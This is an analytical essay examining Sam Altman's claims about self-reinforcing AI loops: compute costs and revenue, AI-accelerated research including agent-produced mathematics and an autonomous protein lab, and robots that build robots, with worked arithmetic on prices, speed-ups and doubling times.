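# Sam Altman and OpenAI on self-reinforcing loops and robots that build robots

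## What Altman wrote in 2025, and the loop between revenue and computing power

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

In two short essays on his personal blog in 2025, Altman wrote that progress in AI leads to more progress. AI helps with the research that produces better AI. Revenue from AI pays for the data centres that run more of it, and he expects robots one day to build more robots and data centres. Each of these is a self-reinforcing loop, meaning a process whose output increases its own inputs. He also thinks people will find the resulting change manageable.

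Altman concedes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "a weakly defined term", and he uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The singularity is a period in which AI changes the world so fast that people can no longer predict what comes next.

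### "Three Observations": intelligence, value and price

Altman published *Three Observations* on 9 February 2025. It centers on a set of claims about the economics of AI. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly data and computing power. This can be written as *I* ≈ *k* · log₁₀ *R*, where *R* is resources and *k* is the intelligence gained each time they grow tenfold. Going from 10 units of resources to 100 adds as much intelligence as going from 100 to 1,000.

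Altman bases this on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data that go into it. He writes that they hold over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get predictable gains. Applying these laws to intelligence takes a further step, because researchers who fit them mostly measure how well a model predicts text, and there is no agreed unit for intelligence.

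Under this logarithmic relationship, each equal gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before, which by itself would discourage investment. But Altman writes that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and he concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

The case for continued spending depends on both claims. If a step takes ten times the resources, its value also has to rise about tenfold, or the spending stops paying off. Value therefore has to grow at least as steeply as cost, and exponential growth alone doesn't guarantee that. As an invented example, suppose a model that costs $1 billion creates $3 billion of value.

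| Steps up | Cost | Value, if it triples each step | Value, if it grows tenfold each step | Value, if the multiplier itself doubles (10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | $3bn | $3bn | $3bn |
| 1 | $10bn | $9bn | $30bn | $30bn |
| 2 | $100bn | $27bn | $300bn | $600bn |
| 3 | $1,000bn | $81bn | $3,000bn | $24,000bn |

With tripling, even the first step loses money, because an extra $9 billion buys only $6 billion of extra value. With tenfold growth, each extra dollar earns as much as the one before. Each dollar earns more than the one before only in the last column, which shows the super-exponential growth Altman believes in.

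He gives no measurement for it, only a thought experiment about software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. He asks readers to imagine an agent that, with a lot of supervision, can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do on tasks of up to a couple of days. He then extends this to a million such agents, and to every field of knowledge work. This might explain the steepness, because a model that can finish a whole job is worth far more than one that can nearly finish it. But Altman is writing about value to society, and a company pays for its next data centre out of the part of that value it manages to charge for.

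Altman's remaining claim is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Whatever AI can do today therefore soon becomes cheap, while the next step up stays expensive because it takes about ten times the resources of today's best model, at today's prices. A company could wait a year for costs to fall, but its competitors might go ahead without waiting.

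OpenAI's price list showed both halves of this in 2025. Companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. In March the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI's new top model, o1-pro, cost $150 per million tokens of input and $600 per million of output, a thousand times the price of its cheapest model, GPT-4o mini. Three months later, OpenAI cut the price of o3, a reasoning model, to slightly below that of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from the year before (Willison, 2025).

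### Checking the price example

To support the tenfold figure, Altman compares GPT-4 in early 2023 with GPT-4o in mid-2024 and says the price per token fell about 150-fold. Over 16 months, that is 150^(12/16), or about 43-fold a year. Moore's law, which he states as a doubling every 18 months, is about 1.6-fold a year.

The published prices don't support the example. OpenAI's developer pages list *GPT-4* at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and *GPT-4o* at $2.50 and $10, a twelvefold fall for input and a sixfold fall for output. Those GPT-4o prices date only from August 2024, when, according to Willison (2024), OpenAI halved the input price and cut the output price by a third, so the model must have cost $5 and $15 at its launch in May.

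Giving a single price for each model requires assuming a mix of input and output tokens. The newsletter piece *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* assumes 80% input. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, use the same mix.

| Model | Input | Output | 80/20 blend | Fall from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.00 | 60.00 | 36.00 | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 7.00 | 5-fold |
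| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 9-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 150-fold |

The table shows a drop of exactly 150-fold in the row below GPT-4o, which is for GPT-4o mini. Altman most likely meant this smaller, cheaper model rather than GPT-4o, the one he names. Starting from a more expensive version of GPT-4 doesn't produce his figure either. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) lists a long-text version at twice the standard price, and the fall from that price to GPT-4o's is still only 18-fold.

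Altman's tenfold fall a year looks like a fair rule of thumb, though his example illustrates it badly. A ninefold fall by August 2024 is about fivefold a year, which is half Altman's rate but still three times the pace of Moore's law. The fall to GPT-4o mini is much faster than his rate, though whether a small model counts as the same "level of AI" as GPT-4 depends on the task. A better test is to compare the cost of similar performance. Aigazine, a minor news site, reported that GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 at $0.67 a task, while an early version of o3 had scored 75.7% at $200. That is a fall of about 300-fold in roughly a year, but on only one test and with one pair of models.

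### "The Gentle Singularity": the loops and the dates

In his February essay, Altman wrote that the effects on society would be large if the observations continued to hold. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, he dropped that condition and wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return.) He added that the least likely part of the work, the insights behind systems such as GPT-4 and o3, was already done.

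This essay sets out three loops. Altman emphasises research most. Scientists already use AI to build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the full-grown version, AI systems would do the research themselves. He gives the financial loop one sentence, about a "flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout". The third loop involves robots. He writes that if people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots can then run the whole supply chain from mining to factories, they can build more robots, as well as chip plants and data centres.

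Altman expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity as machines take over the building of data centres. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, one dollar buys enough electricity for about 29,000 queries. Electricity must therefore be a very small part of what OpenAI spends on answering a question, and any large fall in that cost would have to come from chips, buildings and staff.

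The two essays also contain forecasts with dates on them:

- 2025: agents that can do "real cognitive work", which Altman described as having already arrived.
- 2026: "likely" systems that can figure out novel insights.
- 2027: robots that can do tasks in the real world, which the year "may" bring.
- 2030: one person can get much more done than in 2020, to a striking degree.
- The 2030s: intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant".
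- 2035 (from the February essay): anyone should be able to call on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

Altman hedges more with each year from 2025 to 2027, moving from a plain statement to "likely" to "may". He mostly drops the hedges for the 2030s, where his forecasts are hardest to check.

Altman ends by proposing that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he describes as guaranteeing that AI systems work towards what people collectively want over the long term. The next step he proposes is making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any one person, company or country.

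### Who is paying for the data centres

The financial loop is the easiest to test because companies publish accounts. In theory, AI companies use revenue from their models' services, together with money from investors who expect more revenue, to pay for data centres. They use these to train better models and serve more customers, which increases revenue again. The loop can sustain itself on revenue, but if it depends on investors' money, it lasts only as long as they expect more revenue.

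Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. He puts that quarter's spending at 84% of the four companies' total for 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, gives about $410 billion for 2025. The companies' own plans for 2026 add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. On these figures, annual growth rose from about 64% in 2025 to nearly 80% in 2026. A self-reinforcing loop could produce that pattern, but so could a rush of optimism, and telling them apart requires evidence about income.

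Cloud companies have customers for their computing power. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the quarter's results, gives cloud revenue of $46 billion at Amazon, up 39% over the year; $33 billion at Microsoft, up 48%; and $31 billion at Google, up 103%. Not all of that comes from AI. Microsoft also held $677 billion of signed commercial contracts that it had yet to fulfil.

Spending has nonetheless outrun income. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. In that quarter, according to the same report, it was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Google's parent Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, partly because some outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn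 profit* that Alphabet's capital spending came to 121% of its operating cash flow. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. The rating agency S&P expects the largest builders as a group to stay cash-negative through 2027 and to recover only by 2029. A data centre is paid for up front and earns the money back over years, so these deficits don't mean that the investment has failed. But companies that used to fund their growth from profits now need lenders and shareholders to keep the flywheel turning.

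OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its audited accounts show $34 billion of spending in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, up from $8.8 billion the year before, according to 赵's *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*. The headline loss was $38.5 billion, but most of that came from a one-off accounting charge tied to the company's change of legal form. Revenue grew about 3.5-fold and costs about 2.7-fold, which is consistent with the loop Altman describes. However, OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, about $17.2 billion, more than it took in from all its customers.

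The gap between OpenAI's spending and its revenue widened in 2026, although the measures for the two years are not identical. The 2025 loss, excluding non-cash items, was around $8 billion. For 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports an expected cash burn of $45 billion, about 80% above the earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion for 2026, so more than half of the cash it spends this year would come from sources other than customers.

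Some of the investment comes from suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, which rents out computing power, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia can expect to get part of their money back as orders. This speeds up the loop, but it also makes the suppliers' sales a weaker sign of what final customers will pay for.

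OpenAI's plans for compute still kept growing. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares the company's February target of about $600 billion by 2030 with the $856 billion in a July presentation, though the later figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure. The same presentation forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, close to ten times the 2026 figure, and a combined cash shortfall of $278 billion in the years leading up to it.

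Altman thinks OpenAI has been too cautious so far. In July 2026, on the podcast Invest Like the Best, he recalled that when OpenAI first asked cloud companies, chip makers and energy suppliers for capacity on this scale, nearly all of them called the idea completely crazy. In his view, the bets then proved too small (transcript in 龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). That month he also said that OpenAI had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets" (Podcast Alpha, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*).

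He was speaking in a summer when OpenAI's sales were growing quickly. They rose 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, but then stopped growing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualized revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and some 20% below the company's target. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, although a source said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Two months is a short period, and a poorly received model and strong rivals explain part of the stall. Anthropic, a competitor, raised $81 billion on the stock market in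 November. Money that moves from one AI company to another still pays for data centres, so the industry's loop can continue while OpenAI's own stalls.

### The salesman's forecast

Altman raises money on the strength of these claims, which is an obvious reason to distrust them. When he writes in an essay that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop, he is also making an argument for investing in OpenAI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, the interviewer said people had long thought of him as one of Silicon Valley's great fundraisers, and Altman agreed that the skill had turned out to be useful. Asked who would pay for about a trillion dollars of infrastructure deals, he said he expected OpenAI's revenue to cover them, and that the company would help its partners with financing until it did.

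His later recollections slightly strengthen the suspicion. In the July 2026 interview, he said that OpenAI's great worry in early 2025 had been whether the revenue would come at all, and that the company had spread its efforts across consumer apps and media as a hedge. "Three Observations", which he published in early 2025, doesn't mention this worry.

A motive doesn't make a claim false, and outsiders can check much of this one without trusting Altman. Public prices per token contradict the 150-fold example but roughly support the tenfold rule. The large technology companies report capital spending and cash flow every quarter. OpenAI's finances are harder to check because it is private and its annualized revenue follows no accounting standard. Nobody can look up the super-exponential value of intelligence, and the argument depends on it most, so this is where Altman's interest in the answer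 should count against him most. Revenue is the closest available test. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), about three times the 2026 figure and twice its annualized rate in November.

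## Can AI do a decade of research in a year?

In discussing the research loop, Altman writes that if AI can help people do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", progress will obviously be quite different.

The strongest case for this doesn't need a machine that rewrites its own code. Today's models already write software and analyse results for the people who build the next model. If the next model does those jobs better, the one after it arrives sooner, even with people still in charge. There is also a gain in numbers. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, while a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, so a model as good as one researcher soon becomes thousands of them. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.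 (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

### Are scientists two or three times more productive?

According to Altman, some scientists report that AI has already doubled or tripled their productivity, and he presents this as a sign that the loop has started. He cites no study for the figure.

The best study from those months found the opposite, though it covered programmers rather than scientists. Between February and June 2025, METR (2026) asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to Dubach (2026), the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, so the scientists Altman heard from could have been sincerely mistaken.

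The tools then improved. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

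METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times faster, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use it to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour that would otherwise take days, even though the dashboard isn't worth days of work. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was about 1.3 times in March 2025, shortly before Altman's essay, according to Clawdbytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026). Even these figures may overstate the gains, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, as Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling* points out.

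Little evidence therefore supported Altman's claim in June 2025. By 2026, the speedup he claimed was plausible for some tasks, but it was still high as an estimate of the increase in the value of what people produced.

### What a tenfold speed-up requires

Doing a decade of research in a year means going ten times faster, so even a threefold gain falls far short. Whether a tenfold gain is possible depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up work that takes a share *p* of a project's time by a factor of *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

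A project that needs six months of thinking and six months of lab work would still take six months if AI made the thinking instantaneous, so it would only be twice as fast.

| Share of time AI can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

Even if thinking were instantaneous, a decade of research would fit into a year only if the work AI can't speed up made up at most a tenth of the original time. To fit the decade into a month, that share would have to be under 1%. Software development is far from meeting either condition if AI only writes the code. Dubach puts coding at 25% to 35% of the work, so eliminating it would make the whole process about 1.3 to 1.5 times faster.

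This arithmetic assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of lab work, but more of one may partly make up for less of the other. If better thinking let the team in the example skip two-thirds of its experiments, lab work would take two months and the project would finish six times faster. How far Altman's claim holds in a given field depends largely on how much lab work better thinking can replace.

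### Mathematics

Mathematicians have very little to wait for, because a proof needs no laboratory and a program such as Lean can check every logical step within hours. In September 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it.

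*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's agents produced the proof. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. People chose the problems and decided where to concentrate the agents, but the ideas they passed between groups came from the agents.

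Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would do 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time. That is an upper limit, since fewer agents may have been running at times, and agents can duplicate each other's work.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that credit for the solution is in dispute because OpenAI began working on it after hearing rumours, which it later traced to related work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before it was released.

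Altman put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at about $10 million, according to *山姆·奥特曼最新访谈* (AGI 2050, 2026), a Chinese translation of his October interview on Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). The figure is believable. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The proof took about 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at the same rate, though the agents ran on a stronger model whose costs OpenAI hasn't published. Altman also said OpenAI had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on mathematics overall. He bet that within a year of the proof, OpenAI could reproduce it for a hundredth of the cost. Under the rule in his February essay, a tenfold fall every 12 months, the cost would only drop to a tenth. He expects the rest to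 come from smarter models and better ways of organising agents.

The result also confirms Altman's forecast that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. He never defined a novel insight, but a solution to a Millennium problem meets any reasonable definition. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, had predicted only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

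### AI research and its need for compute

For the loop to work, AI has to speed up AI research itself, which a proof about fluids doesn't do. On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI said it was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes the second goal as AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously. The Information attributes the forecast to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and gives the later date as March 2028. Altman wrote at the time that the company might fail completely at this.

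On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Since OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring, the usage figures it published with the announcement are more informative than the announcement itself.

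By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The 2028 system would need to plan and to work without such help, since Fortune (2026) describes it as able to set its own research questions.

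OpenAI still says it is making strong progress towards the March 2028 date. But its *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, described the goal more modestly, as AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research while working with its staff. The company could reach that goal without an AI that completes whole projects alone.

The objection about slow experiments applies here too, because researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it, which takes chips and time. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, and names compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate as limits. Its researchers were each running a record number of experiments by August, but they also had much more compute than in 2025, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

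An episode that month suggests that compute was already scarce. OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. We would expect this if researchers already had more experiments in mind than they had chips to run. In that case, extra ideas from AI would mostly add to the backlog of experiments.

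Developers can get around part of this limit by testing ideas on small models, using scaling laws to predict how those ideas will do on large ones, and finding better algorithms that reduce the compute each experiment needs. But small tests sometimes mislead, and developers still have to train the large model in the end. To that extent, the research loop depends on the financial loop to keep funding more chips.

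### Cells, materials and patients

Waiting is hardest to avoid in sciences that rely on physical experiments. Cells take time to grow, and a trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes five years. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate ideas without physical experiments.

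Optimists reply that AI can reduce the number of experiments scientists need by choosing better ones and replacing others with simulations. But a simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it, which limits its use in poorly understood areas. AI can also direct automated laboratories, where robots run many experiments at once. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with GPT-5.

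In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe their search for a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and chemicals. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, and software rejected any that the robots couldn't make. The robots prepared the rest on plastic plates with 384 tiny wells and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds and six months, the system tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, only two of which had fundamental design flaws.

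The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more of it per litre. Not all of this improvement was due to GPT-5. After the third round, staff changed the DNA template, improved the cell extract, and gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the previous record-holders' paper. Costs then fell sharply, but nobody can say how much each change helped because they were made together. Smith and colleagues compared their recipe with a published record, not with what human scientists or a simpler search program could have achieved using the same robots. The study tested nearly 30,000 mixtures, so it is better evidence for the value of fast laboratories than for the hope that AI will need fewer experiments.

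The recipe may not carry over to other proteins either. The team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins and detected nine, only six of which showed up in a standard gel test.

The timing is more encouraging for Altman. A plate usually had to incubate for about 20 hours, so with enough equipment to run each round's plates side by side, six rounds would have needed only about five days of incubation. Most of the six months presumably went to preparing chemicals, waiting for machines and improving the method, and the last three rounds took two months. More robots and better planning could shorten much of that. They would speed up a drug trial far less, because most of the time is spent waiting to see what happens to the patients.

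## Can robots build more robots and data centres?

More robots would speed up slow laboratory work, and more chips would clear the backlog of experiments in AI research. Altman's third loop is meant to provide both. In June 2025 he wrote that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off", and that the same was true "in some sense" of data centres able to build other data centres. He presumably meant that AI running in one data centre would control the robots that build the next.

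### The first million robots

In Altman's loop, people make the first million humanoids and robots do everything after that, including refining minerals and driving trucks. He gives no date for any step and doesn't estimate how long one round takes. He says only that if robots could do all this, progress would obviously be much faster. Few people would dispute that, but they disagree about whether robots can do it and how soon.

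Making the first million robots is probably the easy part. Manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids by May 2025, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI. But the world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests that these factories could be converted, much as American car plants were converted to make military aircraft in the Second World War, and could then make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. Nobody will convert a car plant, though, until robots can do enough useful work to find buyers, and running a mine or a refinery takes a great deal of skill.

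### What the doubling time decides

If the number of robots doubles every *T* years, a starting stock of *N*₀ grows to *N*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. Starting from Altman's million:

| Doubling time | Robots after 5 years | Robots after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 million | 1 billion |
| 2 years | 5.7 million | 32 million |
| 3 years | 3.2 million | 10 million |
| 6 years | 1.8 million | 3.2 million |

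The last row is roughly today's pace, since Forethought says the world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double. A billion robots would transform the economy, but ten million working day and night would do the work of perhaps 30 million people, in a world with more than three billion workers.

A slowly growing robot fleet also has to use a larger share of its output to replace worn-out machines. If robots last five years, a fleet that doubles every year uses only about 3% of its output for replacements, because it was so much smaller five years earlier. A fleet that doubles every three years uses nearly a third.

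### Forethought's estimate

Forethought agrees that robots could build more robots, but expects this loop to start later than the one in AI research and to run more slowly at first. Physical work is more varied than AI research, and developers have much less data on how people do it. Robot technology also improves more slowly. By Forethought's estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and AI chips double their performance per dollar about every two years, while robots take one to four years. A company can copy a trained model immediately, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

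Forethought divides the growth into three stages. The first needs no robots, and Altman's essay omits it. Workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches what they do and advises them as they work. Forethought multiplies a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office staff moving into manual jobs, and rounds the result to tenfold. These gains are loose guesses, and the one from office staff depends on millions of people agreeing to change careers.

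Altman's loop is the second stage, in which AI-directed robots do all the physical work. Forethought imagines many factories and machines that together make all their own parts, rather than a single humanoid that copies itself. Most of these machines would eventually not be human-shaped. In the third stage, microscopic machines copy themselves much faster, as small organisms do. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time.

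For the second stage, Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturing adds about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of machines and buildings it uses. If all that value took the form of new machines and buildings, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks that better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.
- **From wages.** An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, which stretches the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one.

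The first calculation covers only manufacturing. Factories buy their ore, fuel and electricity from other industries, so those industries would have to double just as quickly. The second calculation assumes a robot that can do everything a person can but costs the same as today's much less capable machines.

Forethought's estimates of the initial doubling time also vary, from around a year in its main text to "a few years" at the end of its appendix. In the table, the shorter time gives a billion robots and the longer one gives ten million.

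Forethought then expects growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. It thinks the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, a middle value, a fleet that starts with a three-year doubling time needs nine years to reach the faster rate and has only about 13 million robots after ten. A fleet that starts with a one-year doubling time doubles its growth rate at year three, again at year four and a half, and so on. The formula gives an infinite number of robots by year six, so growth would have to hit some physical limit before then. The starting speed therefore matters even more than the table suggests.

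Economic models give a figure nearer the slow end. According to 80,000 Hours, work by the research group Epoch AI implies that the economy would grow by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years, if a general-purpose robot cost less than $10,000. Today companies can use their profits to buy more machines but can't manufacture more workers, and extra machines add less and less when the number of workers stays the same. Robot workers would remove that limit. Forethought puts the price of current humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000, so it would have to fall by a factor of 3 to 15 while the robots became far more capable.

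### Inputs the robots don't make

All these estimates treat robots and factories as one mass that grows together. In practice a robot contains thousands of parts, and a shortage of one can stop production. Closure is the share of its inputs that a self-copying production system makes itself. Even at 99% closure, the 1% of inputs that must come from outside can limit how fast the system grows.

As an invented example, suppose that robots make every part of a new robot except one controller chip. There are a million robots at the start, and their number could double every year. Outside suppliers make two million of the chips in the first year and 10% more each year after that, and nobody stores the surplus.

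| Year | Robots they could build | Chips available | Robots built | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0m | 2.0m | 1.0m | 2.0m |
| 2 | 2.0m | 2.2m | 2.0m | 4.0m |
| 3 | 4.0m | 2.4m | 2.4m | 6.4m |
| 5 | 9.1m | 2.9m | 2.9m | 12.0m |
| 10 | 27.0m | 4.7m | 4.7m | 31.7m |

For the first two years, the chip supply doesn't limit production, and the fleet doubles annually. From the third year, it limits how many robots can be built. After ten years the fleet has about 32 million robots instead of a billion, and its growth keeps falling towards 10% a year, a rate at which the fleet doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3 years. Adding robots can't speed this up, because most of the fleet's capacity is already idle.

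The robots' owners could still ease the shortage. If engineers cut the amount of the scarce input in each new robot by 20% a year, production could grow by 1.1/0.8, or about 37% a year, and the fleet would eventually double every 2.2 years. High prices would also encourage suppliers of the input to expand faster. The most complete solution is for robots to make it themselves, where they can.

### Permits and parts

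Altman returned to the subject in October 2026 on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will point its robots at building data centres* that Altman called self-replicating data centres "within grasp". He described AI controlling robots that run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build data centres. He said people talk a lot about AI that does AI research but much less about this. He had made the same complaint a year earlier in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, where he also mentioned chips that design their own successors.

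Collison asked whether permits and parts, rather than labour, were holding data centres back. If they are, using robots for construction wouldn't remove the main constraint. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this would end the shortage "over a long period of time". In effect, he proposed to raise closure. That is a reasonable answer for parts, but it doesn't address permits, and it would take too long to relieve the shortage OpenAI faces now.

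Robots and data centres need memory chips and processors, some of which are among the hardest things people make. Asked why high prices hadn't brought more of them to market, Altman said, "I think the invisible hand is failing right now." According to Constantin, Altman explained that memory makers remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories, so they are careful. Their caution looks sensible, because a new plant pays off only if demand lasts for years, and AI companies still rely on investors for much of the money they spend. Robots could make a plant cheaper and quicker to build, which would reduce the owner's risk, but the owner would still have to bet on future demand.

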